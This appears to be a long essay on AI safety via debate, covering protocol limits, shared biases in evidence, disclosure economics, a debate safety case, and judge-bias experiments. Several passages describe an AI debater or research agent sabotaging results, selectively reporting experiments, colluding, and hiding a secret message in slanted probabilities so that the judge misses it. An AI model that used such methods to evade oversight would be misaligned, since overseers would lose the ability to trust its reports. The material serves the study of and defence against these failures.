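Even the slower case is better than answering all 99³ (about 970,000) leaf questions. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one answer from the oracle, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree.

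The limit on sensitivity has to suit the depth of the argument. Each step of the logical recipe splits a claim into two, both of which must be true, so each step has a ρ of 2, which is within a limit of 4. But after ten such steps, Bob has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false claim in one run. Obfuscated arguments remain possible under these rules, but Bob now knows how many runs he needs to expose one.

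Li and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each individual question, and following the protocol honestly is each debater's best choice whatever the opponent does. This should make it easier to train a pair of debaters, because Bob doesn't need a new strategy for each version of Alice.

### A limit on oracles that can only be queried

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if all it can do with the oracle is ask it questions. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, and each leaf asks a different question, a checker that is wrong with a probability of at most δ needs at least

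(1 − 2δ) · ρ^d

answers. For an error rate of 10% and three levels, this comes to about 51 answers if ρ is 4, and 100,000 if ρ is 50. The bound applies even if Bob is honest, the checker can see the whole tree, and it chooses each question in the light of earlier answers.

The proof compares a world where every answer Alice gives is true with one where a few leaf answers are different, just enough to reverse the conclusion. These leaves lie where the checker seldom looks. Unless the checker queries one of them, it sees the same evidence in both worlds and has to give the same verdict. The covered coins posed the same problem, except that here the checker can query any leaf but has too many to query them all.

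The bound applies equally to a person, a thermometer or a search engine, provided the protocol can only query it. A faster oracle takes less time per answer, but neither speed nor accuracy reduces the number of answers required.

A protocol can need fewer answers if the verifier has more information about how the oracle works. Li and colleagues cite classical results in which a verifier that can inspect a computation does far better than one that can only query it. They doubt that this could work for human judgement, since one would have to "read the code" that produces it. But when a program answers a leaf question, its code may be available. Related leaves can also reduce the number of checks needed. If ten papers analyse the same dataset, one check of the data may answer ten questions. The debaters may also find a different argument with a lower ρ, for example by running a large new trial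 instead of counting votes among old ones.

### Who chooses the rule

In Li and colleagues' protocol, the rule for combining the smaller claims is fixed before the debate, while Alice chooses the claims as she goes. Both the rule and the claims she chooses can affect whether she wins.

Suppose the judge requires support from at least two thirds of the papers. Alice's 66 papers are exactly two thirds of 99, so one error would overturn her conclusion, and ρ rises from about 4 under a simple majority to 66. If the limit on ρ were 10, Alice would lose even if all 66 papers were sound.

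The rule also allows rejecting a split that isn't obviously valid. This matters because Alice might leave out papers that contradict her claim. If she lists only 99 of 150 relevant papers, every answer about a listed paper can be true while her claim about the majority is false. The rule must therefore specify which papers count, just as the plan for the caffeine review must specify its database.

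### When studies share a bias

A majority vote is most convincing when the studies are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of Alice's 66 papers has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least 17 are wrong depends heavily on how correlated the errors are.

| How the errors occur | Chance that at least 17 of the 66 are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 0.02% |
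| All 66 together | 10% |
| In the worst pattern with these odds | 39% |

Stability caps the damage at the last figure, ρ times 10%. The measure already allows for related errors, so a shared bias doesn't contradict the theorem. But a shared bias can raise the chance of error far above 10%, and can also hide the errors from the oracle.

Random checks work very well when a reviewer can see the shared flaw, because any paper Bob picks will reveal it. The flaw is much harder to catch when each paper looks sound on its own. For example, 66 studies might report that a lake has warmed and 33 that it hasn't, and all 66 might have used the same model of sensor, whose readings drift upwards. A reviewer who reads any of the 66 will find careful work and call it correct. Alice wins every run, because the protocol only guarantees an outcome that matches what the oracle would say.

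Testing one of the sensors against a different type would expose the problem in all 66 studies, but Bob cannot request that test. He can only object to the sensitivity or pursue one of the claims on Alice's list, and she has no reason to list a claim about sensors. The combining rule would have to cover such cases from the start, perhaps by giving all studies that share a sensor a single vote. The count would then be 33 to 1 against warming. If the sensors were accurate, that rule would discount the 66 studies too heavily, so someone who knows the field would still have to decide how much independence to require.

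### The debate safety case

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will not cause serious harm where people plan to use it. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent runs in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The main danger they examine is sabotage, such as false results that mislead the company's safety research.

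The company trains the agent through prover-estimator debate and continues to train it during use. Buhl and colleagues argue that the agent will then be right most of the time, and that its remaining mistakes will be tolerable in this setting. The company also runs several debates on each finished paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them.

The argument that debate leads to correct answers relies on an imaginary procedure, M, which would follow every possible line of argument and consult a simulated human judge at the end of each. M would take far too long to run, and debate is supposed to reach the same answers faster. Training can reproduce M only approximately, so the argument needs the stability assumption, which is that M's answers remain true when its inputs change slightly. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to support this assumption and leave the space for evidence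 blank. The agent gives no answer to questions for which the assumption fails, so it is of little use if the assumption fails for most research questions.

Buhl and colleagues also assume "good human input", meaning that people's judgements at the leaves are not systematically wrong about the world and that the model simulating those people does not systematically misrepresent them. Trial debates could provide evidence about people's judgements, particularly in mathematics, where researchers can compare them with known answers. But success in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, researchers may overlook biases they don't know about, and nobody knows how small the bias has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest giving judges better tools, choosing the number and type of judges more carefully, and letting debaters block claims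 that people are likely to misjudge.

Checks that don't rely on the judge's opinion could reduce the need for both assumptions in some places. A mathematical proof with 10,000 steps is extremely sensitive, because one bad step can ruin it. But a proof checker can check every step and return one answer, so the debate can treat the whole proof as a single leaf. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for less precise ones. Similarly, running a program lets the debate treat a long computation as a single leaf. These checks also replace a person's answer with one that doesn't depend on human biases.

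AI research offers many opportunities for such checks because many of its results come from code. If the agent invents experimental data, rerunning the experiment could expose the fabrication. Refereed delegation could narrow a dispute about a long training run to one operation. If the agent hides a bug in its code, Bob could name an input on which the program fails. If it misreports an earlier paper, a certified quote could correct it. Buhl and colleagues also worry about misleading experimental set-ups, which a rerun would not expose. The code would return the numbers in the agent's paper, but a person would still have to judge whether the experiment had measured the right thing.

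## Choosing and framing evidence that is true

The research agent in Buhl and colleagues' safety case could run twenty experiments and write up only the three that support its conclusion. Every number in its paper would be correct, and anyone who reran those three experiments would get the same results. A reader who doesn't know about the other seventeen could still draw the wrong conclusion. Debate relies on the opponent to bring up what the first debater left out. Economists have studied when this works, using models in which people can withhold evidence but can't forge it.

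### A seller and a sceptical buyer

A judge can sometimes learn everything a single adviser knows, even with no opponent. Milgrom (1981) made this argument in *Good News and Bad News* about a seller who knows a product's quality and a buyer who doesn't.

Suppose an inspector has graded a used car from 1 to 5. All grades are equally likely, and the car is worth $1,000 times its grade. The seller can show the inspector's certificate or withhold it, but can't alter it. If buyers pay the average value of $3,000 when they see no certificate, sellers with a 4 or a 5 will show theirs to get more. Buyers will then realise that a seller who withholds the certificate has at most a 3, and will pay less.

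| Grades that sellers still hide | Price without a certificate | Sellers who now gain by showing theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $3,000 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | $2,000 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | $1,500 | 2 |
| 1 | $1,000 | none |

A buyer can skip these rounds by assuming from the start that any seller who stays silent has a grade of 1. Every seller with a better grade then shows the certificate, even though they care only about the price.

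This works only if the buyer knows that the seller has a certificate and which grades the seller would want to hide. A buyer who reads nothing into silence could pay $3,000 for a car worth $1,000. The judge in the digit game had this weakness. The people who judged consultants at New York University had good reason to be sceptical, but they couldn't tell what a consultant was holding back because they didn't know what else was in the story.

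### Opposed interests and a naive judge

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, like the sceptical buyer. If the decision-maker is neither, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for much of what the decision-maker lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

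Suppose a driver damaged a fence, and a judge must decide how much the driver owes the owner. The repair cost $4,000, and both sides have a copy of the invoice. The judge starts with a guess, infers nothing from either side's silence, and accepts the invoice if either side produces it.

| Judge's first guess | Award if only the owner can show the invoice | Award if both sides can |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $4,000 (the owner shows it) | $4,000 (the owner shows it) |
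| $6,000 | $6,000 (the owner keeps quiet) | $4,000 (the driver shows it) |

If the judge guesses wrong, the side that would lose money can correct the guess. The award therefore doesn't depend on what the judge guesses, but it would change if the invoice were for a different sum. So when both sides are present, even this naive judge passes both parts of the test for dependence on the judge and on the world.

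Adding a second party helps only if that party wants something different. If the owner and the owner's builder both gain from a high award, neither will correct a guess of $6,000. In AI debate, a zero-sum reward is meant to prevent this, but it can fail if the debaters find a way to cooperate.

The judge's task is easy in the fence example because both sides certainly have the invoice, the invoice answers the whole question, and the judge has time to read it.

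### When a silent party may have nothing to show

Suppose that only some used cars have been inspected, and the buyer can't tell which. A seller whose car got a poor grade can keep quiet and pass for one whose car was never inspected. Dye analysed this kind of problem in 1985, with managers and investors in place of sellers and buyers.

If half of 100 sellers have certificates, those with a 1 or a 2 will hide them. The 70 silent sellers are then the 50 without certificates, whose cars are worth $3,000 on average, and the 20 hiding certificates, whose cars are worth $1,500 on average. Together, these 70 cars are worth $2,571 on average. A seller with a 3 does better by showing the certificate and a seller with a 2 by hiding it, so nobody has a reason to change.

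| Share of sellers who have a certificate | Grades that stay hidden | Price without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $1,000 |
| 90% | 1 | $1,714 |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | $2,571 |
| 10% | 1 and 2 | $2,936 |

The buyer's opinions matter again. A buyer who thinks 90% of sellers have certificates will offer $1,714 for a silent seller's car, and one who thinks half of them do will offer $2,571 for it.

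An opponent can't always fix this, because it may also lack the evidence. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) summarises a model by Shin (1994) in which two parties dispute a sum of money. Each party has some chance of receiving proof that the true sum is above or below a certain amount. Shin finds an equilibrium in which each party shows only the proofs that help its own case.

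In the dispute about the fence, suppose nobody has the invoice and the damage was either $4,000 or $6,000, with equal probability. If it was $6,000, the owner may have a photograph that proves it was more than $5,000. If it was $4,000, the driver may have one that proves it was less. Neither side shows a photograph. A judge who thinks the owner would have had one 90% of the time, and the driver only 50% of the time, should hold the silence mainly against the owner. The probability of $6,000 is then

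0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

A judge who thinks the driver keeps better records, and so reverses the same two percentages, should put the probability at 83%. Nobody has shown either judge anything false, and the two disagree only about who tends to take photographs.

This should matter less in a debate about a story that both debaters have read. On the open web, a debater who doesn't cite a study may be hiding it or may have failed to find it, or the study may not exist.

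### Evidence that proves only part of the case

Most evidence is less decisive than an invoice. Suppose ten people could have committed a theft. Both debaters know who did it, and the only available evidence is that each of the nine innocent people has an alibi. A debater would have to present all nine alibis to prove the thief's guilt directly, but needs only the accused person's alibi to refute a false accusation.

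The judge can use this difference by letting Alice accuse somebody and Bob present one alibi, then believing Alice unless the alibi belongs to the person she accused. If Alice loses heavily when Bob refutes her, she will name the thief, and the judge will learn who it was without seeing any alibi. Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied a model of this kind, in which debaters can make statements as well as bring evidence against an opponent's claims. Glazer and Rubinstein report that Lipman and Seppi argue that "little provability" is enough for the listener to believe a party whom nobody has refuted. The cat-or-dog game also depends on the threat of refutation.

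The rule fails if some false claim has no evidence against it. If one of the nine innocent people was at home alone that night, Alice can accuse that person as safely as she can accuse the thief. A judge choosing between the two accusations would have to rely on an impression of what thieves are like.

### Five facts and time for two

A judge may also have too little time to hear everything. Glazer and Rubinstein study this with five equally important facts, each of which supports either Alice or Bob. Whoever has at least three facts on their side should win. Both debaters know all five facts and the judge knows none. A debater can show only facts that support their own side and can't lie about them.

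If the judge could hear three facts, Alice could show three in her favor and win whenever she deserved to. Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two in total, and count how many of the 32 possible combinations of facts lead to a wrong verdict.

| Who speaks | When Alice wins | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice shows two facts | Any two facts | 10 |
| Alice shows two facts | Two neighbours, with the facts arranged in a circle | 5 |
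| Alice shows two facts | Two from facts 1, 2 and 3, or both of facts 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both show one fact at the same time | Best possible rule | 5 on average |
| Alice shows one fact, then Bob replies with one | Best possible rule | 3 |

The best rule they find for a debate in turns limits Bob's replies:

| Alice shows fact | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
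| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose facts 1, 2 and 5 support Alice, and facts 3 and 4 support Bob. Alice shows fact 1. Bob needs fact 2, but it supports Alice, so he shows fact 3 and loses. Fact 3 is as important as fact 2, but Bob would have shown fact 2 if it had supported him. The judge, who has seen only facts 1 and 3, can therefore infer that fact 2 supports Alice.

The rule gives the wrong verdict in three cases. Alice wins when only facts 1 and 2 favor her, or only facts 3 and 4, and she loses when facts 1, 3 and 5 favor her. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule for a debate in turns does better, and that every rule that does equally well will look inconsistent to somebody who just weighs the facts. Under this rule, neither fact 1 nor fact 3 is a good enough answer to the other.

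People seem to have a similar intuition. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent has proved that it got worse in Bangkok, and the student has time to reply with only one city where it improved, choosing from Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any other city. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. The cities were equally good evidence, but someone who answers Bangkok with Brussels seems to admit that Manila got worse too. The samples are small, and Glazer and Rubinstein say the idea needs more experiments.

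A judge can also draw such inferences from a single adviser. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a model by Fishman and Hagerty (1990) in which a speaker can present only one of several equally good pieces of evidence. Under the best rule, the pieces have a fixed order, and the judge takes the choice of a later piece to mean that all the earlier ones were unfavourable.

Suppose an adviser wants the judge to accept a claim and can present one of three studies. Each study has a two-thirds chance of giving the right answer, and the judge starts out 50% confident that the claim is true.

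| What the adviser presents | Judge's probability with a fixed order | Judge's probability without one |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 67% | 58% |
| Study 2 | 50% | 58% |
| Study 3 | 33% | 58% |
| Nothing | 11% | 11% |

Without a fixed order, the judge learns only that at least one of the three studies was favourable. The same rule could apply to the research agent with twenty experiments if it had to number them before running any. If the agent then presented the ninth, the judge could infer that the first eight were unfavourable.

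Under all these rules, the judge interprets the debaters' choices in an agreed way instead of weighing the facts. Somebody has to fix that interpretation before the debate, because without an announced rule the judge has to guess how the debaters choose. Glazer and Rubinstein show that their best rule is still one possible equilibrium when no rule is announced. But so is a simpler pattern, in which Alice shows the first fact in her favour and Bob shows the next one in his, and that pattern produces seven wrong verdicts.

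Letting the debaters make claims is a more reliable improvement. Alice lists three facts that she says support her, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them supports him. This gives the right verdict in all 32 cases, and the judge has to hear at most one fact. Claims had the same advantage in the debate about an odd or even number of coins. But the judge still has to accept that there are five relevant facts and that they count equally.

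### Winning correctly while conveying something else

A debater who can't change the verdict may still influence what else the judge comes to believe. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the honest debater can prove it in several ways, but the debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater might therefore show records of skipped inspections instead of photographs of cracked beams. The judge would reach the right verdict, but would also form an opinion about maintenance that nobody had debated.

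Another of their examples, about searching a list, also works for a warehouse with three faulty units in one wing and one in the other. Somebody who checks units at random and stops at the first faulty one has a 75% chance of finding it in the wing with three. Any faulty unit proves that the warehouse contains one, but its location also suggests which wing is worse. A searcher who wants to blame the east wing can look there more often and still bring back only units that really are faulty.

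Holland and colleagues work out the mathematics for the doubly-efficient protocol in which Alice states a probability at each step. Alice has a secret yes-or-no message. She adds a small amount Δ to every probability if the message is yes and subtracts Δ if it is no.

With K = 1 and a slant below 0.04 percentage points, if Alice would otherwise have won 70% of the time, she still wins about 69% to 71% of the time. With a slant of 0.33 points, she wins at most about half the time, and slightly above that she almost always loses, because Bob's own estimates reveal the slant.

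**How much the record reveals.** The share of the secret that the record reveals over T steps grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it levels off. A slant twice as large therefore needs a quarter as many steps to reveal the same share.

Alice can choose any slant small enough to keep her winning and rely on a long debate to build up its effect. But the debate would have to be so long that the theorem is less alarming than it may seem. With a slant of 0.04 points, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. In the caffeine review, which has 3,000 entries, Δ²T would be about 0.0005, so the effect the theorem guarantees would be negligible.

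This calculation assumes that the judge sees only the yes-or-no entries and not the probabilities behind them. In the protocol, the judge sees a probability only when Bob challenges it, but Holland and colleagues show that this one number can reveal the whole secret. If honest estimates are always whole percentages, for example, Alice can write 75.3% for yes and 74.7% for no, and anyone who knows the code can read her message from the decimal. A debate that people can read in full would offer many such opportunities. Holland and colleagues list changing the precision of the reports as a direction for further work, and rounding would stop this trick.

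The paper's measure counts the information the judge could extract, whether or not the judge notices it. It therefore covers both a hidden code and a biased impression of the bridge, but it doesn't show that anybody's beliefs would change. The paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show that training would produce such a debater.

The proposed remedy is a challenge to Alice's average error over the last W steps. It works because small errors in the same direction add up, while an honest Alice's random errors mostly cancel out. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when she is right. With K = 1, an Alice who slants every step by at least 1/(150√W) wins at most one in 150 debates.

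Catching a slant of 0.04 points requires a W of at least 256. The judge then has to check 256 steps, with a separate sample of answers for each. With the published constants, that comes to about 11 billion answers, compared with 19.9 million for an ordinary challenge.

The check also tests only for errors in one direction. If Alice slanted odd-numbered steps upwards and even-numbered steps downwards, she would presumably pass, since her average error would be close to zero. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee limits the strategy they studied and doesn't make the record confidential. The check also can't help with the bridge, where the inspection records and the photographs are both accurate and Alice has only chosen between them.

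### The same facts in different words

The judges in these models respond only to the facts they see and to the debaters' choice of facts. Real judges may also respond to how the facts are worded. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of wording by rewriting one side of a debate while keeping the story behind it the same.

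The debates used four short detective stories with known solutions. In "The Diamond Necklace", a hostess leaves her necklace on a bed and it disappears during a party. One guest, Fiona Duncan, wears pointed heels that leave dents in the carpet. Another, Colonel Barrow, wears a baggy suit with large pockets. One AI debater accuses Fiona, the actual thief, and the other accuses the colonel. Each debater describes the scene, makes the accusation and then rebuts the opponent. The instructions forbid them to invent facts. The judge reads the debate but not the story.

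Liu and colleagues wrote one plain debate for each story. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to one opening fact and measures everything else against it.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses technical language, so that a witness's mistake about a time becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".
- **Fallacies:** the debater uses one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as pretending that there are only two possibilities.
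- **Verbosity:** the debater makes a longer argument, with an additional reason and the facts that support it.

The last style changes the wording and also gives the judge facts that the plain version left out. The other three change the evidence less.

There were 64 rewritten debates, with two versions of each style for each side, and 4 plain ones. After exclusions, the sample was 369 people recruited online, who each judged one debate and received a small bonus if they identified the culprit.

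| Side with the rewritten argument | Judges | Share who chose the first speaker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The first speaker did 17.2 points better with the rewritten argument than when the second speaker had it. Half of this, 8.6 points, is the average shift towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). But compared with the plain debates, rewriting helped only the second speaker. With only 72 judges for the plain debates, this difference between the speakers could be due to chance.

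The separate estimates for the four styles are too uncertain to compare.

| Style | Shift towards the rewritten side, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of these shifts is statistically significant on its own. The largest is for verbosity, which also added facts. The other three average about 8 points, so the overall result probably doesn't depend on verbosity alone.

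Several features of the experiment could have made the shift larger than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues tried each rewritten debate on six language models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The opponent's words also stayed the same, so no opponent pointed out a fallacy or explained the jargon. Finally, wording probably matters most when the facts leave a judge undecided, and the plain debates gave judges little help, since only about half of the judges identified the culprit.

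Training could also increase the shift. Liu and colleagues told the debaters which style to use and did not tailor anything to the individual judge. A debater that had practised on the same judge thousands of times might find something more effective than jargon. The average shift of 8.6 points therefore applies to these debates and judges, and it could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Judges rarely knew what had influenced them. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read a rewritten debate said they had noticed some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% could say which side had the rewritten argument. These judges chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%, p = .014). Noticing the style may have protected them, or people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. The judges who identified the rewritten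 side were no better than the others at finding the culprit.

Many judges also explained their decision. Those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. In "The Diamond Necklace", where Fiona's heels were physical evidence, the figures were 85% and 25%. But in the story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Relying on physical evidence didn't seem to stop judges from being swayed by an argument's style either, since 69% of those who relied on it chose the rewritten side.

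### Speaking first

Speaking order may have mattered more than the wording. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater who accused the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

However, Liu and colleagues never changed the speaking order within a story. The debater accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so those last two may simply have been harder to solve.

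Some of their other data make this explanation less likely. The stories come from a website where readers vote on who is guilty after reading the whole story. The culprit received 57% and 35% of the guilty votes in the two stories where the accuser spoke first, and 42% and 64% in the two where the accuser spoke second, so the second pair was no harder for people who had read the whole story. The six language models also read the plain debates, and they chose the first speaker's side in only 9 of 24 verdicts, whereas people chose it 71% of the time.

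Still, these are only four stories, and the debates leave out much of the original text. Running the same debates with the speaking order reversed would show how much of the difference comes from the order.

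## Questions that no available check can settle

The detective stories Liu and colleagues used each had a known culprit, so the researchers could tell which judges were right. Many questions have no answer key, and a judge who saw all the available evidence might still be unable to settle them. People may disagree about what a word means or what matters most. The deciding event may be years away, the list of things to check may be endless, or the relevant facts may lie inside a neural network that nobody can read well.

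### What counts as a suit

In 2025, the website Polymarket let people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had made a point of wearing military-style clothes during the war with Russia. Under the rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, "yes" required an authentic photograph or video of him in a suit, taken and released between 22 May and 30 June. A "consensus of credible reporting" would decide the outcome.

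On 24 June, Zelensky attended a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, a collared shirt and trousers, without a tie. The photographs were public, and the dispute was about what to call the clothes. According to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*, most media outlets covering the event called them a suit. People who had bet "yes" argued that the rules made the media's opinion decisive. Their opponents replied that the jacket was too stylised, that he wore no tie, and that a similar outfit in May had not counted as a suit in an earlier market. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* quotes a menswear expert who thought that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one.

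| What "wearing a suit" could mean | How to check it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most credible outlets call it a suit | Count the reports | Yes |
| He wears a jacket, trousers, a dress shirt and a tie | Look at the photographs | No |
| The outfit differs from the one that failed in May | Compare the photographs | Probably no |

Each reading leads to a question that someone can answer, but no photograph shows which reading is right.

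Polymarket leaves such disputes to UMA, a blockchain service. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless someone challenges it within a set period, between two hours and two days. UMA's token holders end a dispute by voting, whereas a dispute on Arbitrum ends when a program executes one step.

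Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes about the suit.

| Dispute | Not a suit | Suit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | 94.00% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | 94.55% | 5.44% |

The middle column combines "no" with "no suit yet". On 8 July, the market resolved to "no" after $242 million of trading. That sum counts every trade, so it is larger than the amount people could win or lose at the end.

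The lopsided votes are weak evidence about the suit. UMA's voters vote in secret and lose money if they end up in the minority. So a voter who thinks the outfit is a suit but expects the others to say it isn't has a reason to vote "no". The ruling on the earlier market gave voters a good idea of how the others would vote. Critics also worried that a few large holders could decide the vote and bet on the result. The Defiant reports that the ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens used in an average vote, and that all UMA tokens together were worth only $95 million. It adds that nobody has proved manipulation.

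Whether or not the vote was fair, the verdict depended on who judged, because most of the media and the voters with most of the voting power gave opposite answers about the same clothes.

A debate would not have avoided this, although it could have brought out the competing readings sooner. The remedy is to choose a reading before anyone bets. Orrery's *Zelenskyy wears a suit and tie during next Trump meeting?* describes a later market whose rules required a jacket, trousers, a dress shirt and a necktie, and linked to a picture of an outfit that would not count, so a judge with a photograph can apply them.

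Nobody can foresee every ambiguity. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 on Polymarket by October 2025, or about 0.4%. They gave language models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed events and asked which would lead to disputes. The best model was right 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from later events, such as conflicting reports, but the models may just have been bad at spotting ambiguous rules.

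Language models did much better at predicting UMA's rulings after a dispute had begun. The best one agreed with 89.58% of 259 rulings. Such predictions might make arbitration cheaper, but they don't show that the rulings were right. The models could also search the web, and although they were told to use only information from before the ruling, some may have seen the outcome.

### A reservoir in 2056

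Suppose a town asks whether its reservoir will run dry before 2056. The question is clear, and the town will eventually be able to answer it by reading a water gauge. But a developer training debaters today can't base their rewards on future readings. Rewarding them according to the judge's current estimate would only teach them to persuade the judge.

Later scoring can help with related questions that resolve sooner. The debaters could state probabilities for next year's rainfall and water use, and receive their rewards a year later. They could also practise on the past by using records up to 1996 to argue about what had happened by 2026. Practising on the past works only if the debaters don't already know the outcome, which is hard to ensure with models trained on much of the web. In both cases, the developer has to assume that skill on the practice questions carries over to the next thirty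 years, when the climate and the town may change in ways the records don't cover.

Scores are also noisy. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between it and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The better forecaster scores 0.09 to the other's 0.16 when the event happens, but 0.49 to the other's 0.36 when it doesn't. It takes about 230 independent outcomes before the better forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead. A single reservoir provides one such outcome every thirty years, and reservoirs in the same region share droughts, so their outcomes aren't independent.

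A town that stores its forecasts can still score them in 2056. It will then learn something about which methods to trust for the next thirty years, but too late to change what it built in the meantime.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill lasts. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) discusses Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which identified amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate over several years, and a brief training in probability improved other people's forecasts one to two years later. These results don't show that the skill works for events decades away.

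A debater can also mislead the judge with a scenario. Irving and colleagues point out that if each step of a simulation involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the chance events so that every step is plausible but the result is extremely unlikely. Suppose one year in five is dry, and Alice describes a future in which the reservoir fails after ten dry years in a row. Each dry year is plausible, but the chance of ten particular years all being dry is about one in ten million.

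Bob might expose the misleading scenario by counting its dry years, because random variation should have produced some wet ones. But Irving and colleagues doubt that every misleading scenario contains a number that would expose it. Bob could also describe an equally plausible future in which the reservoir stays full. That would show that one scenario can't settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could use the same reply against a reasonable forecast. Irving and colleagues leave the problem open.

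### No safer design exists

Suppose Alice designs a footbridge and claims that no safer design exists at the same cost. Bob can refute her with one safer design at that cost, if the judge has an agreed measure of safety and a program that calculates it. Alice has no comparable way to prove her claim, because even if she showed the judge 500 less safe designs, one safer than hers could still exist.

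Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that Alice is right that no design is safer than hers, or that one in 10,000 is. If one in 10,000 is safer, a random sample of 500 designs would still have a 95% chance of containing none of the safer ones. Seeing 500 random designs that are all worse than Alice's should raise the judge's confidence in her claim only from 50% to about 51%. If Alice picked the designs herself, they should not raise it at all, because she could have found 500 worse designs in either case.

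Bob's failure to produce a safer design is better evidence, and debate can use it well. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, "Alaska is the best destination" is also a claim of absence, because it means that no destination is better. If the judge can compare any two destinations correctly, two turns are enough under perfect play. Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if it exists, so Alice can win only by naming the best.

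Perfect play means that Bob always finds a better option if one exists. That may be a reasonable assumption for holidays, since both debaters can go through a list of places, but it is much less reasonable for designs that nobody has invented yet. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, they probably overlook the same ideas. The judge would have to estimate how often Bob finds a safer design when there is one, but cannot measure this for designs that both debaters miss.

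Claims of absence are easier to check when there is a finite list of things to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule violates one of 200 requirements, checking one requirement at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the violation. Checking 190 different requirements raises the chance to 95%, and checking all 200 is certain to find it. A mathematical proof or a physical limit can sometimes settle a claim of absence about an infinite number of designs.

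Without such a proof, Alice can make a smaller claim, for example that a search program found no safer design among the million it tried. The judge can check that by running the program again. That is useful to know about a footbridge, but it doesn't show that no safer design exists.

### A lower speed limit

Some disagreements would remain even if everybody knew all the facts. Suppose a town wants to know whether the safety gained from a lower speed limit is worth the 40,000 hours a year its drivers would lose in total. Debaters can argue about the number of drivers, the length of their journeys and the number of serious injuries the limit would prevent. Traffic counts, accident records and trials on other streets can answer these leaf questions, at least roughly.

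The town then has to decide how many hours of driving it would give up to prevent one serious injury. One judge would give up 30,000 hours and another 10,000.

| Injuries prevented a year | Hours lost per injury prevented | Judge who would give up 30,000 hours | Judge who would give up 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | Keep the old limit | Keep the old limit |
| 2 | 20,000 | Lower it | Keep the old limit |
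| 5 | 8,000 | Lower it | Lower it |

These two judges agree about the limit if it would prevent one injury or five, so in those cases the facts settle the choice. They disagree if it would prevent two, and no traffic count can show which of them is right. Debating the facts first is still worthwhile, because the judges may find that they agree despite their different values.

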